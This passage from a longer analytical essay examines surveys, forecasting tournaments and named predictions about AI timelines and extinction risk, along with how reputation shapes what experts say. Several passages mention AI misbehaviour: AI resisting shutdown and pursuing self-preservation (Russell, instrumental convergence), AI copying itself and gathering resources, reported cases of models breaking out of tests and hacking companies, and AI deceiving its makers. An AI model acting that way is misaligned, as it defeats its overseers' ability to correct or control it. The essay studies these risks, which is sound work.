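All three changes brought the date closer. Dorst's argument implies that anyone who could have predicted this should have changed their forecast already. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and the first change was tiny, so the pattern is only weak evidence that researchers respond too slowly. AI Impacts also surveyed a different group each time, and expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, so we can't tell from these medians how far any one researcher moved.

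Answers to a second question make these dates look much less reliable. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to automate every *occupation*, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 median for every task. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. The 2042 date may therefore be a poor guide to when such machines will arrive, but the change since 2016 is still informative because the wording probably affected the answers in the same way each time.

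### The ten per cent

People quote the AI Impacts surveys most often for the median researcher's estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer to the same question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024.

Concern grew, but by less than the apparent doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between a third and a half of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51 per cent did across the three versions. If two in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10 that year, the median would have stayed below 10. The average answer rose from about 14 to 18 per cent between the two years.

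In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent, while the expected arrival of powerful AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. These results can be consistent because the main version of the extinction question sets no deadline. An earlier arrival gives experts a reason to raise their estimate only if they think the extra years would have made powerful AI safer.

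Campaigners sometimes leave out half of the question, which covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Some researchers may have been thinking mainly of futures in which people survive but lose control.

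Critics also object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

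His refusal may matter more than his complaint, because it removed a sceptic from the sample. If as many people declined for his reason as answered, and all of them would have said less than 10 per cent, the share giving at least 10 per cent would fall from 51 per cent to about 26 per cent. Nobody knows how many people declined for that reason. The survey also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This could bias the results in either direction.

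### What counts as a catastrophe

Other surveys have produced higher and lower numbers, often because they asked different questions. MIT researchers and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts judged that, if people carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years. This sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts result partly because a catastrophe here could be a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts thought affordable precautions would reduce every risk, though five would stay above 10 per cent.

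In autumn 2026 Cybernews, a news site about computer security, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to describe the same survey and leads with this majority for slowing or pausing. Yet when Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use by people and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects, both ahead of AI that pursues the wrong goals.

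The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak. A third group said nobody knew enough to give a number, so surveys that report only a median leave such people out.

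| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| MIT and colleagues, 2025 | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Cybernews, 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% of researchers gave at least 10% |
| *Svenska Dagbladet*, 2026 | Extinction, or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 80%, with some refusing |

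Researchers can also think a catastrophe fairly likely without giving it much of their attention. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 per cent of the researchers surveyed focused on existential risk. Most worried about who uses today's systems and how, though more than 3 per cent worried about controlling future AI. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster decades from now and still worry mostly about current uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

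The word "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, causes more confusion. Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of respondents thought AGI already existed, yet only 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough to reach it. A few people must have given answers that are hard to reconcile, unless they were unsure whether current methods had produced what they counted as AGI. More than half thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. In the AAAI survey of 475 people described in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, about three quarters doubted that scaling up existing approaches would be enough. The two surveys asked different people different questions,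 so comparing them doesn't show that doubt has faded since 2025.

### Forecasts that came due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2042 or extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried to address this problem by asking the same people about both the near and distant future. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They worked first alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

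IDM reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of near 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so its question left out the loss of control that AI Impacts includes. Months of argument hardly reduced the gap between the groups.

By the summer of 2025 the institute could score some of the near-term questions. Four of these were about AI, and the results were much higher than most participants had expected. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to those results.

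| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, underestimated it more. But when the institute scored all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was. Correctly predicting that AI will progress quickly in mathematics doesn't necessarily give someone special insight into whether AI will kill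 people.

In 2025 the institute started a larger panel of more than 300 experts that it surveys repeatedly. One of the first questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the fastest, AI could do years of research in days and replace any software engineer. Readers understood the result as a 23 per cent chance of that scenario, but the institute had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the closest match. Critics also complained that even the slowest scenario had AI close to human level in many fields, so respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view. This could make experts seem to expect faster progress than they did.

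The panel's dates for AGI are later than those in many headlines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it did arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition was demanding, since AI had to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In 2022, the superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts on all four tests, but they now predicted slightly faster progress. Based on recent AI test results, the institute thinks the median expert still expects too little progress.

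### When the two camps tried to persuade each other

The tournament's participants had many topics to cover, so perhaps they hadn't argued about AI for long enough. In 2023 the institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger, most of them superforecasters, and had them spend weeks on that question alone. They read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

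The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25 per cent to about 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups' estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart, even though participants had been paid to understand each other and apparently did.

The sceptics and the worried largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and both put the chance of it by 2100 at around 90 per cent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also surprisingly close. The sceptics gave AI about a 30 per cent chance of leaving humanity extinct or much worse off, and the worried gave it about 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about this century. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would respond to warnings, and that killing everyone is very hard, so anyone predicting it needs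 strong evidence. The worried thought that building something more capable than people, with aims of its own, is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise.

The best crux they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. TVW mentions reports that models have since broken out of tests and hacked into real companies. Those incidents are relevant but don't settle the question, because a system that breaks out for a few days may still be easy to switch off.

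Under Bayes' rule, a sceptic who reasons well may hardly change their forecast after a surprising result. Suppose the result is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. (This figure is invented, and is generous for a result such as an AI winning a mathematics medal.) A sceptic who started at 0.12 per cent should then move to about 0.48 per cent, which looks like no change at all to a worried onlooker. Reaching the worried group's 20 per cent would take about four such surprises, each independent of the others, because the odds have to grow about 200-fold. The calculation doesn't test whether 0.12 per cent was a sensible starting point.

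### What AI experts know about the argument for danger

Sceptics may also be slow to change their minds because they have never heard the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and about 10 per cent answered.

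One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

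Field saw two clusters of belief in the answers, which he called "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe, and to prefer that nobody build AGI soon. The two groups may be less distinct than these names imply, because the same pattern can also appear when views lie on a single scale with most people near the middle. Before the reading test, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

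The experts who were least worried about AI tended to know the least about AI safety. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view.

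Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain scepticism better than real disagreement does, but there are at least two other explanations. People don't usually learn the vocabulary of a subject they find unconvincing. The correlation may also come largely from a handful of safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work because they were worried. All of the averages Field gives for this group are exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven people. Assuming safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on his five-point familiarity scale, that difference alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to anybody else.

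The worried respondents had a gap in their knowledge too, since safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. A sceptic could equally say that more time with real systems would make these researchers less worried.

A randomized test could separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each participant read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no statistically significant effect. He suggests that people may be defensive.

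The result is too weak to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about one point out of five, or somewhat smaller ones if the analysis adjusted for each person's earlier answers. A few minutes with an essay shouldn't move a researcher that far anyway, especially one who has heard its argument before. One respondent did give a reason for objecting to a passage, which was that it extended a trend line into the future as if trends never stop.

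### Predictions with names on them

Surveys combine many people's forecasts, so it is also useful to grade the predictions of well-known individuals. To be fair, the same standard should apply to everyone. The forecaster must have said what would happen, preferably by when, and a forecast that comes true after its deadline counts as a miss.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, later called MIRI, 2001 | Its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
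| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about training; at best early about reading scans |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, early 2022 | At least a 16 per cent chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
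| Paul Christiano, early 2022 | An 8 per cent chance of the same thing | It happened |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | In 2029 AI will still fail at least three of five tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not yet due |
| Marcus, March 2024 | By the end of the year there would be several models as good as GPT-4, price wars, no great leap beyond it and no cure for made-up facts | Mostly right |

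People remember these famous predictions for the same reasons they remember Rutherford's, so a success rate calculated from them would be misleading. They do show that both sides have been wrong. Hinton and Yudkowsky, who warn about AI, have both expected too much too soon. LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, predicted a limit that OpenAI's chatbots passed within about a year. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, did well when he limited his predictions to a single year.

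Christiano, a safety researcher who is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, gave the Olympiad result an 8 per cent chance. Unlikely things happen, so the result did not make his forecast simply wrong, as it would have made a flat prediction that it wouldn't happen. But Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so an observer who began with equal trust in their views on the speed of progress should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky's by two to one. The result does not test his much higher estimate of the danger.

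The opinion site Townhall overstates Hinton's prediction, describing it as a claim that radiology would cease to be a profession within five years. It also reports that Hinton called the prediction "way early" in a June 2026 interview. He said cheaper readings had led hospitals to order more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and only read scans.

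Hinton's "way early" is the timing defence from Tetlock's list, and he doesn't set a new date in the remarks Townhall quotes. The rest of his explanation is much better, because he names two auxiliary assumptions that failed and that anyone can check. He had assumed that demand for scans would stay the same and that reading scans was the whole job. The same assumptions could fail in other professions, so he should be less confident when he predicts their end. Townhall argues more broadly that if Hinton could be this wrong about a field close to his own, politicians and activists who know less should be less confident when they call for bans and heavy regulation. But Hinton misjudged hospitals more than he misjudged AI, and his mistake is little evidence of whether a very capable system would obey its makers.

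### A new test or an excuse

LeCun offered the question about the table as a test that text-trained models would fail, and they passed it. His defenders can say that a chatbot that answers correctly is repeating patterns and doesn't understand tables. They might be right, but saying after the models passed that the test didn't measure understanding changes the criterion.

People often have to change a criterion because a test that seemed good can turn out to be easy for reasons unrelated to the ability it was meant to measure. Psychologists revise questionnaires for the same reason. Changing the criterion becomes an excuse when the forecaster would have counted a failed test as support for his view but doesn't become less confident when the machine passes. In an honest revision, the forecaster admits that the old prediction failed, becomes somewhat less confident in the theory behind it,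 and says what result would count next time. Marcus's five tasks for 2029 are a good example of the last part, since he published them in advance and offered to bet on them.

Experts who worry about AI risk face the same problem. Some of their older arguments emphasized how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value, and the danger of machines that follow an instruction to a disastrous conclusion. Language models turned out to produce fairly good descriptions of what people value. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore have become more optimistic. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them.

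Their early writing partly supports them, since it does distinguish understanding human values from caring about them. But Barnett was asking about something between the two, whether people could write down values for a machine to follow, and on that question language models do seem to be good news. Someone worried about AI can accept this and still think the main danger remains. But anyone who claims we learned nothing either way from language models has to explain what it would have meant if the models had been bad at human values. If that would have been evidence of danger, the opposite result must be some evidence of safety.

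Officials can also declare a forecast wrong too early. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian version of an *MIT Technology Review* article by Lovely, describes how the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 put worriers on the defensive. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was now effectively disproved. Yet most of the prominent forecasts still had years to run, and a forecast for 2030 had not failed in 2025. One disappointing model should have made the expected dates slightly later, just as one impressive model should make them slightly earlier.

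### What anonymity leaves for reputation to explain

Concern for reputation is a less plausible explanation for experts shifting less than expected in the surveys and tournaments, because the organisers did not attach names to individual answers. The experts in the MIT study rated each risk anonymously to reduce the pressure to conform, and AI Impacts reports only totals and averages. A superforecaster who privately thought extinction had a 10 per cent chance would have gained little in public by entering 0.38 per cent.

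This is evidence against the cynical view that either side's forecasts are just for show. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reports that many researchers regard company leaders' claims about imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin. Some of those claims may be, but about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and most of them had no product to advertise and no audience to impress. The sceptics in the institute's tournament also kept their very low estimates when there was no audience to applaud them for it.

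Public image may still have some influence. People who answer anonymously still hold beliefs they formed among colleagues, which pluralistic ignorance may have distorted. Superforecasters may also want to look accurate to themselves and to the organisers. Whether people have to sign their names could also affect who gives an estimate. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people working on long-term problems with AI, wondered whether publishing estimates under people's names selects for lower ones. The commenter offered this as only one small possible effect among several, alongside chance and the respondents' knowledge of who was asking.

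## How reputation affects what AI experts say about risk

Surveys let researchers answer anonymously, but legislators and voters mostly hear from experts who speak under their own names. Those experts may have reasons to sound calmer or more alarmed than they are. Each side of the debate over AI risk accuses the other of giving in to these pressures, usually with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

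### Russell on defensive colleagues

Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that researchers were avoiding a serious problem. Engineers usually build AI to pursue a fixed objective, but people can't specify everything they want in an objective. A very capable machine with a flawed objective could do great harm, and it would resist being switched off because it couldn't then achieve its objective.

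In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book, Russell collects replies he has heard to warnings about superintelligent AI, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He was more surprised by a panel of AI researchers, whose report on life in 2030 said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible", although their field had been trying to build such intelligence for decades. Russell compares this claim to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for it, and he suspects it came from "tribalism", an instinct to unite against anything that looks like an attack on AI.

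Russell infers the sceptics' motives from the weakness of their arguments. But people also argue weakly about things they haven't thought much about, and most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence. Russell's opponents can attribute motives too. He quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that people fear new technology because they don't know what it will do to their livelihoods and sense of self. Russell calls this ad hominem, but his own charge of "tribalism" is also ad hominem. But he also answers the sceptics' arguments one by one, so a reader can accept his answers and ignore his claim about their motives.

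Russell answers people who say superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because we can't say in advance how long a solution will take.

### Stigma on both sides

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, gives some direct evidence of pressure to keep quiet. He says that after he and a colleague wrote about how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, they heard from senior researchers who worried about what such a publication might do to the development and funding of AI. Their concern for the field's public image is much like Smalley's over nanotechnology. Yampolskiy doesn't say who the researchers were or how many there were. He also lists names that critics have called people who worry about AI, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "crypto-religious".

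Yampolskiy is a committed advocate of concern about AI risk, and his paper adds to the stigma against scepticism. He calls some sceptics deniers, compares them to people who deny climate change, and appeals to a consensus in the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried. A student who read the paper would learn that sceptics also face social disapproval.

The stigma against worrying about AI risk has probably weakened. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes Russell's book as valuable partly because it showed that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. With so many signatories,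 including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, this worry no longer marks someone as eccentric, at least inside leading AI companies.

### What Bengio says he was avoiding

Yoshua Bengio read Russell's book before publication and publicly recommended it as essential reading. In his 2023 essay, Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He continued his research, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and that its benefits would come long before its dangers.

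When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures. He found some, which suggested it was still far from the deliberate reasoning he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. Within a month or two, though, he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 was better still, and he thought its makers had probably changed little except computing power and data. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and he signed a letter asking for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4.

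Bengio found the change painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like thinking you had done the right thing all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". In the essay he says that people in this position tend to dismiss such thoughts or turn to reassuring arguments.

Bengio's account is almost entirely about self-image, meaning what he could bear to think about himself. He mentions public image only briefly, writing that it is hard to accept having been wrong "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". An expert protecting a public image believes in the danger but keeps quiet about it. Bengio describes not letting himself take the danger seriously, so in 2019 he would presumably have given an anonymous survey the same reassuring answer he gave his colleagues. His account is therefore evidence of motivated reasoning,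 and perhaps dissonance, among AI researchers, but it gives little support to the idea that they hide their fears.

Bengio's account has limits even as evidence of motivated reasoning. He was describing his old views after he had abandoned them, when they could easily have looked to him like evasions. Some of his old reasons were also good, since the systems in his laboratory were incompetent compared with people. When a much better system appeared, he revised his forecast within months. The weak step in his 2019 reasoning was from "far off" to "not yet worth acting on", which Russell disputes with his asteroid argument. If wanting to continue his work affected Bengio's judgment, it probably did so at that step.

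In January 2026 Bengio put the psychological point more strongly, telling Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that people don't allow themselves thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are. He was talking about AI companies, which he thinks have come to see their own work as inherently beneficial, and about himself before he began to worry about his children's future. He also gives technical reasons for concern, and the World Economic Forum (2026) quotes him as saying that there are theoretical grounds for being almost sure that neural networks won't behave well. The two accounts are compatible, since emotion can explain why someone finally examined an argument without being the reason they accepted it.

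Bengio has also become more hopeful, "by a big margin", because of his research at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. He wants to build a system he calls Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that he now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it, because he can see a way to prevent loss of control.

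We should be as suspicious of this optimism as of the reassurance he believed in 2019. He feared that he had helped to build something dangerous, so he would very much like to find that he can make it safe. LawZero, which had raised about $35 million from donors, also needs other people to believe that he can. But Goldman notes that his optimism is uncommon among researchers who focus on catastrophic risk, so he isn't just repeating his new colleagues' views. Other researchers can check the mathematics behind it without having to guess at his feelings, but he had not yet published it when he spoke to Wiblin.

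Bengio doesn't think every disagreement about AI risk needs a psychological explanation. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* reports that he considers the split among scientists overplayed, and that he and Yann LeCun differ over the timeframe. They could disagree about that without either of them protecting his reputation.

### What employers can forbid

Tenured professors can usually say alarming things without losing their salaries, but company researchers have more to fear. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, so he may have left to avoid embarrassing the company rather than because it had forbidden him to speak. He was also 75 and famous, which made it easier for him to leave.

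OpenAI's exit agreements gave its staff a stronger reason to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

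The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names.

OpenAI's terms covered criticism of the company, not opinions about AI in general. A former employee could have signed and still told a reporter that AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. But people who have signed such a promise are likely to also avoid related subjects, and outsiders couldn't tell who had signed. We don't know how much concern this suppressed. The Loss-of-Confidence Project asked scientists whether they had kept quiet about doubts over their own findings, but there seems to be no comparable survey asking AI researchers whether they have kept quiet about their fears.

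### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training language models, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports his claim that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

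Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces a follow-up in which he said that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about future systems that improve themselves.

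Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said he was speaking in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Coxon claimed that people who build AI are afraid of it, and that what they say in public differs from what they believe. Hubinger confirmed the first claim for himself. The evidence for the second is thinner. Coxon was reporting what other people had told him, and he named nobody in the post. Hubinger replied "correct here" to the post that made both claims, but he went on to discuss only the first. Neither he nor Marks said that he had told the public less than he believed.

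It is also unclear what the executives had supposedly softened, because some had been blunt in public for years. *On AI Doom* lists several examples. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a really bad outcome at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk has put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. If Amodei gives the same figure in private but sounds more frightened, only his tone differs. Showing a difference in substance would require comparing what the same person said in public and in private about the same question at about the same time.

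People can soften what they say about risk without saying anything false. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to Coxon's resignation by saying it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Hubinger said the company had no plan for superintelligence. Both statements can be true, because even the strongest safeguards in an industry may be inadequate, but someone who heard only Anthropic's statement would be reassured.

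We also can't tell from the replies how common the fear is. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) names nine researchers and executives who spoke up, including Coxon, and asks why they took so long. If the leading companies employed 3,000 researchers and only 5 per cent of them agreed with Coxon (both figures are invented), that would be 150 people, easily enough for such a list. Those who disagree also have less reason to post.

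Marks's claim about seniority would be fairly easy to check with an anonymous survey that recorded employees' job grades. If it were true, there would be two possible explanations. One is that senior staff know more about unreleased models. The other is that the people at the top were worried before those models existed, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns.

paddo agrees with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that the replies were a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had been hiding once enough others do so. Lichtenberg offers a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In that case a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The two would look much the same on X, but a preference cascade requires people to have hidden their views beforehand.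 Some plainly hadn't. Hubinger has published research since 2019 on how an AI might deceive its makers, and the open letter had come out in July. Much of what seemed like a revelation in September was already on record, and the public just hadn't been paying attention.

### Whether the warnings are hype

Critics of the AI companies make the opposite accusation, that the companies profit from warnings. According to Axios, they say that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant firms. On this view, a product that could end the world must be powerful, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". *The AI extinction warning that split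 Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

The accusation doesn't fit Coxon very well. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That makes his resignation a statement against interest, meaning one by which the speaker loses money, standing or employment. He still owns OpenAI shares, which might rise if alarm makes AI look valuable but would probably fall if governments imposed the temporary ban on improving AI that he thinks may be necessary. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

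He also gained a great deal of attention, with 169 million views on his first post by 13 September, according to paddo. But he could hardly have expected that. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was largely timing, because by September many Americans were already angry about AI data centres.

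The critics had a better case about what Coxon actually said. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Coxon's comments to Axios partly support them. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners in future. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, his complaint about Anthropic was that it was taking part in the race at all. Forlini suggests that his lack of detail may have made it easier for others to speak up. This is plausible, but the lack of detail also let them agree with him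 without committing themselves to much.

Critics also questioned his experience. Tenbarge cites a report that he had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most, and the three years he mentioned were mostly at OpenAI. He trained models rather than working on safety. This is a reason to wonder how many senior people at Anthropic he had heard express fear, but it has less bearing on whether they were right to be afraid. Others noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. paddo replies that anyone who leaves a job with a message to deliver arranges something similar, which seems right.

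The benefit to an executive is easier to see. When CNN asked Amodei about the resignation, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Zee News' *It could kill us all by 2030* reports that he then said Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but was criticising an industry that was moving too fast. Coxon had, however, named Anthropic as one of two companies behaving irresponsibly. Amodei used a criticism of his company to support his own proposal, published the day before, to pace AI development without halting model training. He may have meant what he said, but agreeing with a critic also makes a chief executive seem candid and reassures worried staff, and in this case Amodei gave up very little.

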